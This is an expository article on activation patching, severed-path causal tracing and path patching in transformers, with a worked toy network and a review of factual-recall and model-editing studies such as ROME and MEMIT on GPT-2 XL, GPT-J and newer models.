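# Severed-path analysis and path patching: isolating routes of information flow in transformers

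## What restoring a single state leaves open

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network take part in a given behaviour, and what each of them does. Much of it concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. One standard tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input, saves an internal value, and writes that value into the same place while the model runs on a different input. If the model's answer changes, that place plays some part in producing it.

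Restoring a single internal state doesn't show how its effect reached the output. In a transformer, the effect can travel along a huge number of routes, through some later components and around others, and ordinary patching lets it travel along all of them at once. Severed-path analysis and path patching are ways to tell these routes apart. In severed-path analysis, a researcher restores an internal state but holds one type of later component at the output it had before the restoration, so any remaining effect must have gone around components of that type. In path patching, the researcher changes what a component passes along chosen routes and keeps the original value on every other route. The ideas behind both come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that developed around medical and social questions.

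### Routes through a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at each token position as a running sum of the token's embedding and the output of every layer so far. Components read from this sum and add their results to it. Each result stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

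The components come in two types. Attention heads move information between positions, and nothing else in the network does. From the stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets a weight A(i, j), and the head then adds to the stream at position i a weighted sum of the values:

output at i = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j)

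Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices learned in training. In GPT-style models, j covers only position i and the positions before it. The other type, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a two-layer network with a nonlinear step between the layers. It processes each position separately.

One layer of a GPT model thus amounts to a short equation, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, take as the starting point for their work on how such models recall facts:

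new state = h + a + m

In this equation, h is the state that enters the layer, a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of the MLP, which reads h + a. The additions create the routes. Whatever h contains can pass through the attention heads or skip them, then pass through the MLP or skip it, and the same is true in the next layer. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, a 2026 interpretability study, describes the residual stream as the main pathway, with attention modules and MLPs as side roads that add their computations to it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, so a single position has 2^192 routes from bottom to top, a 58-digit number, even without counting heads separately or including moves between positions.

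For very small models, one can write down the routes explicitly. Elhage and colleagues expand a one-layer transformer without MLPs into a sum with one term for the direct path from embedding to output and one term for each head. MLPs break this additivity because an MLP's output for the sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of its outputs for each.

The graph of components and connections still exists, though. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat it as a causal graph in which the input is the cause, the output is the effect, and every component in between is a possible mediator. Interpretability researchers know this graph exactly because they can read it off the code, whereas epidemiologists have to argue for theirs.

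### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Meng and colleagues measure the importance of an internal state with three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. This removes much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns, so the model will probably give a wrong answer. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset the state at one layer and one token position to its clean value, then let the computation continue without further intervention.

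Writing P for the probability of "Seattle" in each run, they define

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The mean of the second quantity over many prompts is the average indirect effect, or AIE.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend corrupting the input with a second prompt instead of noise, because the choice of prompt determines what the experiment can detect. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one, patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the corrupted prompt is instead an Italian version of the clean one, patching finds the parts that represent the language. Patching does not detect components that treat both prompts alike, even if the model needs them. The procedure has changed little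 since then, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still presents activation patching as two prompts and three forward passes.

Restoration, also called denoising, puts clean values into a corrupted run. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted value into a clean run and measures how much of the answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda associate restoration with testing whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and noising with testing whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour going. Route-tracing methods depend on a third operation, freezing, which holds a component's output at a stored value so that it no longer reacts to upstream changes.

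The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" predate transformers. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate causes.

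They studied gender bias. In their worked example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, they edited the text and held a chosen component at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, they left the text unchanged and gave the component the value it would have had after the edit. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention and compare the outcomes, which is impossible in medicine with a single patient, who either takes the drug or does not.

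The indirect effect of a state doesn't show what happened after the patch. In the restored run, later attention heads and MLPs read the clean state, and still later components read what those heads and MLPs have written. The recovered probability is the joint result of all these steps. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two different mechanisms that patching whole components cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal.

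Restoring a single state also doesn't show which earlier layers mattered. A clean state from layer 20 is the product of clean computation in all the layers before it, so restoring it brings back whatever those layers contributed to it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The problem shows up already in a network with four quantities:

a = 2h

m = max(0, h + a − 1)

y = h + a + m

This example applies the layer equation above to one token position, using single numbers in place of a real model's long vectors. The attention output a is twice the incoming state h. The MLP output m is zero until h + a exceeds 1, and then increases. The incoming state h is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The clean output h + a + m is therefore 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the corrupted output is 0.

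Restoring h in the corrupted run brings y back to 5, the whole total effect. In a real transformer, the other positions would still be corrupted, so restoring one state would usually recover only part of the answer. The result shows that h matters, but not whether its effect went through the attention output, the MLP, both, or directly to the sum.

Severing is a way to investigate what restoring h alone leaves open. The researcher restores h but freezes one module at its corrupted output, which is 0 for either module in this network.

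| Run | h | a | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h restored | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| h restored, m severed | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| h restored, a severed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h restored, a and m severed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Severing the MLP reduces the effect by 2, and severing attention reduces it by 4. These reductions overlap, so they are not the separate shares of the two modules. They add up to 6, while the total effect is only 5, including the 1 that h contributes directly. The network has four routes from h to y through attention (a) and the MLP (m): h→y, h→a→y, h→m→y and h→a→m→y. Severing a module closes both routes that contain it, so the contribution of h→a→m→y is counted in both reductions.

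The last two rows of the table support the same point. Once a is 0, severing m as well changes nothing, because the clean h alone only just reaches the MLP's threshold, so m is already 0. An experimenter who severed attention first would therefore conclude that the MLP contributes nothing, while severing the MLP first would show a contribution of 2.

Severing is still informative about a module type as a whole. Meng and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL to argue that middle-layer MLPs are essential to recalling a fact. The measured loss covers every route through the frozen modules, including those that also pass through other components.

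### Effects along a chosen path

Pearl's paper deals with this difficulty in general form. To isolate a direct effect, one can hold all the intermediate variables constant, which blocks every route except the direct one. No such trick isolates an indirect effect, because there is no variable on the direct connection to hold. Pearl's way out is to let the mediator take the value it would have had under the other treatment. With x* as the reference value of the cause, x as its new value, and Z(x) as the value the mediator takes under x, the definitions for a single case are

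total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

With the corrupted run of the toy network as the reference and a as the mediator, the direct effect, with h at 1 and a held at 0, is 1. The indirect effect, with h at 0 and a set to 2, is 3, because a adds 2 itself and pushes the MLP to 1. These sum to 4, but the total effect is 5. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but in general the total is the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the toy network, the reverse change returns h from 1 to 0 with a held at 2, so its direct effect is 3 − 5 = −2, and the total is 3 − (−2) = 5. Vig and colleagues found that the simple sum came close to the total in their gender-bias data, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model.

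The path-specific effect extends the idea from one mediator to any set of routes. Pearl defines it by switching off connections while leaving the variables free to change. The researcher picks the connections on the paths of interest and recomputes the network from the cause onwards. Each component receives new values over the chosen connections and reference values over all the others. The resulting change in the output is the effect along the chosen paths.

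The calculation for the path h→a→m→y again uses the corrupted run as reference. The attention output a, computed from the clean h, is 2. The MLP receives this 2 from a but the corrupted 0 from h, so it returns max(0, 0 + 2 − 1) = 1. The final sum adds this 1 to the corrupted zeros from h and a, so the effect along the path is 1.

In this calculation, *a* has two values at once, 2 for the MLP and 0 for the final sum. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable that passes different values along different paths a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. They show that when such a variable is present, the path-specific effect can't be recovered from ordinary experiments, however many are run.

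Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose one wants to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at what it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia would have to affect survival as though the patient had taken AZT, but affect antibiotic use as though the patient had not, which no trial can arrange. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

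This situation is the norm in transformers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream provides a way around every component. But the obstacle that a clinical trial can't overcome can be programmed around in a neural network. A researcher can compute both values of *a* and pass one to the MLP and the other to the final sum.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turn this into a general construction and tie it explicitly to Pearl's definition: they give every path its own copy of the input. Applied to the toy network, the construction yields

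y = h₁ + 2h₂ + max(0, h₃ + 2h₄ − 1)

with h₁ for the path h→y, h₂ for h→a→y, h₃ for h→m→y and h₄ for h→a→m→y. With all four copies equal, this is the original network. Severing the MLP sets h₃ and h₄ to 0, and severing attention sets h₂ and h₄ to 0. A path-patching experiment can set h₄ alone, which no intervention on a whole component achieves.

### The same connection from two baselines

Setting h₄ alone changes only what the MLP receives from attention, through the connection a→m. In the clean run, the MLP receives h = 1 and a = 2. If only that connection is corrupted, the MLP receives 1 and 0 and returns 0. The final sum still includes the clean h and a, so the output falls by 2, from 5 to 3. Restoring only the same connection in the corrupted run gives the MLP 0 and 2, so it returns 1 and the output rises by 1, from 0 to 1.

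The difference comes from the MLP's threshold. In the clean run, *h* has already brought the MLP to its threshold, so the MLP outputs both units that *a* adds. In the corrupted run, one of those units is needed to reach the threshold, so the MLP outputs only the other. Repeating this for every path gives the following results.

| Path | Gain when restored alone in the corrupted run | Loss when corrupted alone in the clean run |
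|---|---|---|
| h→y | 1 | 1 |
| h→a→y | 2 | 2 |
| h→m→y | 0 | 1 |
| h→a→m→y | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 |

Neither column adds up to 5. The two paths that avoid the MLP have the same value in both columns because their contributions add directly to the output. The columns differ only for the paths that meet inside the nonlinear step. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this kind of gap an interaction effect and prove that restoration and noising measure different quantities whenever it is not zero.

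Restoring the path h→m→y has no effect, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the output by 1. The path therefore carries something that the output depends on, provided that a is also clean. *PatchLens* gives the usual interpretation of an unchanged output, that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that does not follow here. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the pure form of the pattern on this path as an AND gate, where restoring either of two inputs does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, because either input alone keeps the output correct. Restoration finds both inputs of an OR gate.

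The term "indirect effect" does not specify this choice of baseline. Mueller and colleagues define it as the output of a normal run minus the output after an intervention on the component. With the clean run as the normal one, the attention output a in the toy network scores 5 − 1 = 4. Meng and colleagues define it by restoration, which gives the same component 3 − 0 = 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note a related conflict in the statistical literature, where some authors call Pearl's natural indirect effect the "pure" indirect effect and reserve "natural" for the version measured against the treated state, which is the clean run in a patching experiment.

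With several mediators, the number of defensible answers grows quickly. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) studies how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass and a liver enzyme, where the earlier mediator can influence the later one. Its diagram has the same four paths as the toy network. Each path's effect can be defined in eight ways, depending on the state of the other three paths. There are 24 ways to split the total effect into four path effects that sum to it, one for each order in which the paths could be switched on.

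The toy network is simple enough that the 24 orders give only two distinct results. If h→m→y comes on before h→a→m→y, the contributions are 1, 2, 0 and 2, in the order of the table. If it comes on after, the contributions are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Both sets sum to 5, and nothing in the network favours one over the other.

Daniel and colleagues suggest that the standard treatment is often a natural baseline in a drug study. A pair of prompts has no such default baseline, and practice varies. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* describes a form of path patching in which every component off the tested path keeps its clean value, which makes it a noising method. A severing experiment is a hybrid because it takes place inside a corrupted run but measures the loss when a module returns to its corrupted output after a restoration. A severing score and a path-patching score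 for the same module in the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong.

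## Severing MLPs and attention in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues introduced severing in their study of how GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes factual statements. They wanted to find where the model links a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", to a fact about it, such as its location in Seattle.

### A thousand known facts

The experiment only makes sense for facts the model completes correctly, since otherwise there is no right answer to restore. Meng and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records they built for the study. They had GPT-2 XL continue each text by always picking its most likely token, and kept the cases where the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They used everything before that object as the prompt and drew 1,000 such prompts at random. This selection criterion is fairly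 weak, since the model gave the correct next token an average probability of only 27.0%.

The corrupted runs used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. Each run was repeated with ten draws of noise, because a single draw might do unusually much or little damage. The mean probability of the correct token fell to 8.47%. The reported average total effect is 18.6 percentage points, and every indirect effect below is compared with it.

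The amount of noise matters more than its shape. At one standard deviation, the total effect became too small to tell important states from unimportant ones. But noise drawn to match the mean and covariance of real embeddings gave similar maps, and so did corrupting one extra token after the subject.

### The early site and the late site

Restoring one state at a time, for every layer and token, produced two clusters of strong effects. One is a "late site" in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This is expected, since the model computes its prediction from the final state at that position, and restoring that state necessarily restores the answer.

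The other cluster, the "early site", was new. It lies in the middle layers at the last token of the subject and peaks at layer 15 with an AIE of 8.7 points, almost half the total effect. The restored probability of 15.0% given in the paper's appendix implies a lower peak of about 6.5 points. The position makes sense because each token in a GPT model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last subject token is the first with access to the whole name.

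Individual prompts vary a good deal around these averages. Restoring a single state at the last subject token raises the probability to 19.5% on average if we pick the best layer separately for each prompt, which is higher than any fixed layer achieves. Some of that advantage is luck, because the best of 48 noisy measurements will nearly always be higher than the measurement at a layer chosen in advance. But different facts may also depend on different layers.

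### Why ten layers at a time

A state at layer 15 contains contributions from earlier MLPs and attention modules. To separate the two, Meng and colleagues restored either MLP or attention outputs instead of whole states. Restoring the output of a single module had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over many layers, with each module adding a small part.

They therefore restored ten consecutive outputs together, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by at most 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs raised it by at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

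Tracing ten layers together reduces resolution, since they make up a fifth of the network. The peak "at layer 17" is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post that examines the study's claims, also points out that the tracing attributes factual knowledge to several consecutive MLPs rather than to a single layer.

The need for windows may also depend on the noise. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) repeats the tracing but replaces the noise with constant values, optimised to do as little damage as possible beyond removing information about the subject. At the last token of the prompt, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 then each had an AIE above 8% on their own, far more than the other layers. Weak results for single modules under Gaussian noise are therefore poor evidence that no single module matters.

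The division of labour between early MLPs and late attention does not hold for every prompt either. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds many individual factual traces without a clear split, including some where MLPs matter at both sites. For subject-verb agreement, which involves grammar but no world knowledge, the order is closer to the reverse, with attention effects strongest around layer 25 and MLP effects strongest around layers 30 to 35.

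Severing was designed to test whether a clean state at the early site needs the MLPs above it to have its effect. Restoring a window of MLP outputs can't establish this, because it shows only that those outputs contain enough information to help. The early state might already be in a form that later attention heads can use directly.

### Severing, step by step

The procedure for one prompt, with i as the last subject token, is as follows.

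1. Run the model on the noised prompt and store the output of every MLP at token i.
2. Run the same noised prompt again and set the state at token i after layer r to its clean value.
3. In every layer above r, discard what the MLP at token i computes and use the stored output instead. Attention modules, and the MLPs at all other tokens, run as usual.
4. Calculate the indirect effect as in ordinary restoration.

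Repeating this for every layer r and averaging over prompts gives a second AIE curve to set beside the ordinary one. Severing changes one term of the layer equation at token i:

h(n) = h(n−1) + a(n) + m_c(n)

Here n is any layer above r, and m_c(n) is the stored MLP output from the corrupted run. The baseline needs no adjustment, because freezing the MLPs in a corrupted run without restoration sets them to the values they would have had anyway, provided the stored values come from the same draw of noise.

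Meng and colleagues describe this as a way to probe path-specific effects, in Pearl's sense, along paths that avoid the MLPs. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls it "severed causal tracing". The cut applies at only one token, so the MLPs at the end of the prompt can still process information that attention has carried there from the subject.

With the MLPs severed, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The change happens in the middle of the network. When the restored layer r is low, the restored state holds little more than the clean name, and the frozen MLPs can't add anything about it. When r is high, the state already includes what the middle MLPs added in the clean run, and later attention heads can use it. Raising r by one layer switches one MLP from frozen to clean, so where the severed curve climbs, the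 MLPs that have just switched are contributing to the restored prediction.

The same comparison with attention severed showed no such transition. The paper takes this contrast as confirmation that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact.

The attention comparison is a weaker test than it looks, though, because only one state in a restored run is clean and the earlier subject tokens remain corrupted. Attention heads at the last subject token have mostly corrupted information to collect from elsewhere, even when they are not severed. Severing them can only remove what they would have gained from the token's own clean state, either by copying from it or by using it to determine which tokens to attend to. If attention combined "Space" and "Needle" in the clean run, the restored state already contains the result from some layer onwards. The absence of a gap therefore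 shows that later attention at this token adds little to the restored state, but it is much weaker evidence about attention's role in producing that state.

### Prompts that break the pattern

The curves are averages over 1,000 prompts. The study's appendix shows ten individual cases, five of which fit the description above. In the other five, either a token other than the last subject token stands out, or no single token does.

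When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, restoring states at "Electric" does little, while restoring states at "Mitsubishi" has a decisive effect. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame". In the wider set of traces, the model seems to retrieve the developer of Windows Media Player at the word "Windows". In another low-confidence case, no run of MLPs within the subject's name is decisive, and the model appears to base its answer, the piano, on the word "performing" in the prompt.

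Such prompts pull both averaged curves towards zero without providing evidence about MLPs, because severing the MLPs at the last subject token removes nothing if that token has no effect to begin with. It is also unclear what the model is recalling in these examples. "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft, and a French title is enough to suggest a French city, so a model could answer correctly without storing anything about that particular media player or woman.

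### What the gap can establish

The severing result is good evidence that, on average over these prompts, MLPs are necessary under specific conditions. When a clean state is present at the last subject token in a low layer and everything else about the subject is corrupted, the correct answer recovers only if the MLPs above that state are free to change in response.

The claim that those MLPs store the fact needs more evidence. They might supply the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or they might recognise the name and convert it into a form from which later attention heads extract the city, using their own weights. Freezing the MLPs would block recall in both cases. The gap between the curves can't single out one layer either, because severing freezes every MLP above the restored state at once. If six layers each supplied a sixth of the information, the severed curve would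 climb gradually over those layers, but it would look much the same if each fact were stored in just one of the six layers and the curve averaged over facts stored in different layers.

Severing also creates a hybrid state that does not occur in ordinary use. Above layer r, the residual stream at the subject token contains a clean description of the Space Needle plus MLP outputs computed for a noisy, meaningless subject. The measured loss therefore reflects both the missing clean MLP contributions and any interference the corrupted ones cause in the components that read the stream next.

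Interference would also be worst in the low layers. Restoring the state after layer 2 leaves 45 corrupted MLP outputs to be added to it, while restoring it after layer 30 leaves 17. Some of the decline in the gap could therefore come from the falling number of corrupted outputs. The attention experiment is partial evidence against this, since it also adds up to 45 corrupted outputs and produces no comparable gap, but attention outputs at that token may be less disruptive. A better control would freeze the MLPs at their average output, or at their output for another real landmark, and check whether the transition stays in the same layers.

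### From the hypothesis to an edit

Meng and colleagues argued not only that MLP modules are necessary for recalling facts but also that they store them, in a range of middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Under this localised factual association hypothesis, each of these MLPs receives an encoding of the subject and adds remembered properties to the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well, citing earlier work in which exchanging transformer layers made little difference to behaviour.

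To test this, they tried to write new facts into a single MLP with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. The method treats the second weight matrix W of the MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token, averaged over texts with different random openings. The value v is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model predict the new object, such as Paris for the Space Needle. The edit is

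W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the change to other stored associations small.

On GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of test cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For neighbouring subjects that the edit should leave alone, the true object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the edit was repeated at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalisation to new wordings peaked at layer 18. The paper interprets this agreement with the tracing maps as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

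The edit changes less than the word "fact" suggests. *But is it really in Rome?* describes using ROME to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave directions past the Colosseum. But it still supplied "Eiffel Tower" when given a prompt about the famous tower in Paris, and it named the Colosseum when given one about the famous tower in Rome. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edits work in only one direction. At most, the edit shows that this layer can supply an attribute when given a particular name.

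### Choosing layers by the severed gap

In the follow-up study, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present MEMIT, which spreads thousands of edits over several MLPs. They chose these MLPs using the distance between the ordinary curve and the curve with MLPs severed.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (MEMIT) traces 501 facts in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The gap between the ordinary and MLP-severed effects was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. Ordinary tracing had been ambiguous for this model, because restoring windows of attention outputs at the last subject token also had a strong effect in the earliest layers. Severing attention did not shift the curve. MEMIT concludes that early attention probably assembles the tokens of the subject's name and is not decisive in recalling what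 the model knows about the subject. That reading is plausible, though the corrupted neighbouring tokens limit this attention test just as they do in GPT-2 XL.

MEMIT spreads the change across the chosen layers. It first finds the state z that the subject token needs at the last of these layers, L, for the model to give the new answer. Then, working upwards, it edits each layer l to supply a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining difference between z and the current state. With six layers, the first supplies a sixth, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, compared with 50.3 for ROME applied one fact at a time. The score combines success on the edited prompts, on rephrasings and on neighbouring subjects.

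This success doesn't validate the gap as a way of choosing layers. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" compared five sets of layers and found that editing more layers helped and that editing late ones was considerably worse. Only one of the five sets lay outside the region that tracing had picked out, so the comparison rules out late layers but leaves most other choices untested.

### Tracing results and editing success

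In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing more strictly than earlier studies, which had compared averages. They reasoned that if tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict, for each fact, where an edit will work.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one by restoring windows of five MLP layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

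A regression over all the layers led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. The failures at layer 28 probably account for much of the high figure for the choice of layer. But the high scores don't fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with tracing effects measured only at the last subject token.

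They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In separate experiments, they erased the true answer, strengthened it, replaced it with whatever the model predicts for a noised subject, or trained the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. The relationship was clearest in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing.

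Hase and colleagues measured the effect of restoring MLP windows, whereas MEMIT, whose practice they criticise, chose its layers by how much the effect fell when MLPs were severed. The size of that drop for an individual fact might predict editing success better. Nothing in their data suggests that it would, but they did not test it.

Their own explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute because all layers write to the same residual stream. In their view, causal tracing shows where a model's representations carry factual information, not where an intervention can best change the model's answer. They credit it with revealing the role of MLPs at the last subject token. They object to treating a successful edit as proof of location, and they doubt the conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable,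 since other work found that swapping layers badly damages a model.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a mechanism by which edits can succeed at layers that don't store the fact. They study patches that change an activation along only one direction. Such a direction can combine a component that differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output with another that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

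Suppose an activation has these two components, in that order, and equals (1, 0) for prompt A and (0, 0) for prompt B. The second component is 0 in both, so the model isn't using it to tell the prompts apart. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes B's activation to (0.5, 0.5). The second component now has a value that neither prompt produces, and this changes the answer. The patch has activated a dormant pathway, even though the layer didn't help distinguish the original prompts.

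The paper shows that a patch of this kind is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the MLP's weights, the kind ROME makes. ROME can therefore succeed by opening a new route through an MLP, whether or not the MLP already stored the fact. This explains Hase and colleagues' result without assuming that the tracing was faulty. It also removes the main independent support for the localised hypothesis, because a successful edit at layer 18 no longer shows that GPT-2 XL stored the fact there.

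Later work has mostly confirmed that tracing is an unreliable guide to the best layer to edit, though results differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effect and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. These correlations are across layers, so even LLaDA's 0.98 doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations across individual facts in GPT-J.

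The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt, even when the fact is the same. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and to layers 12 and 20 with two other phrasings. These are only a few examples, but a storage site should not depend on words that come after the subject, since those words cannot affect the model's processing of the subject token. A trace measures the combined effect of how the fact is stored and how the rest of the prompt retrieves it.

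Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer by editing each fact at every layer instead of using causal tracing. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On GPT-2 XL, using a variant of ROME, editing at the single best layer gave 98.7% rewrite accuracy on CounterFact, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, the figures were 82.6% and 89.0%, while editing at the layer chosen by causal tracing gave only 68.9%. Which layer is best for editing seems to depend far more on the model than on the fact, which fits what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J.

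Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses tracing this way for six models and reports that in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) picked layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B because the gap between severing MLPs and severing attention was largest there. They list Hase and colleagues' finding among their method's limitations.

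## Repeating the factual-recall experiments on newer models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are closely related, so their severing results might reflect one family's design more than a general property of transformers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models: five GPT models, three from Meta's LLaMA family, five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made the last four by further training three Qwen models and one LLaMA model, so they share those architectures, and eight of the 17 models are based on Qwen.

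For each model, Choe and colleagues sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly, a tenth of the number in the original study. They kept the noise at three standard deviations and focused on the last token of the subject.

### Restoration and severing disagree about Qwen

In the first test, Choe and colleagues restored attention or MLP outputs in the corrupted run. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar pattern, in which restoring early MLP outputs had a strong effect. ("Early" here includes layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues call a middle layer.) In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues took this as a sign that these models store facts in early attention modules.

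The second test repeated the severing experiment from GPT-2 XL. Severing early MLPs removed much of the effect in every model family. Severing early attention made little difference in Qwen, although the restoration results had suggested that early attention was important there.

To look into this conflict, Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly each module's effect was spread over the layers. They used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

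G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L · Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the AIE of layer i, and L is the number of layers. G is 0 if all layers contribute equally, and 27/28, or 0.96, if a single layer of a 28-layer model contributes everything. In the two smallest Qwen-based models of the main comparison, the attention effects were highly concentrated and peaked at layer 4, counting from 0. Choe and colleagues then severed only the layers with the most concentrated effects and recorded how much of the AIE disappeared.

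| Model | Attention peak (layer) | AIE lost, attention severed | MLP peak (layer) | AIE lost, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
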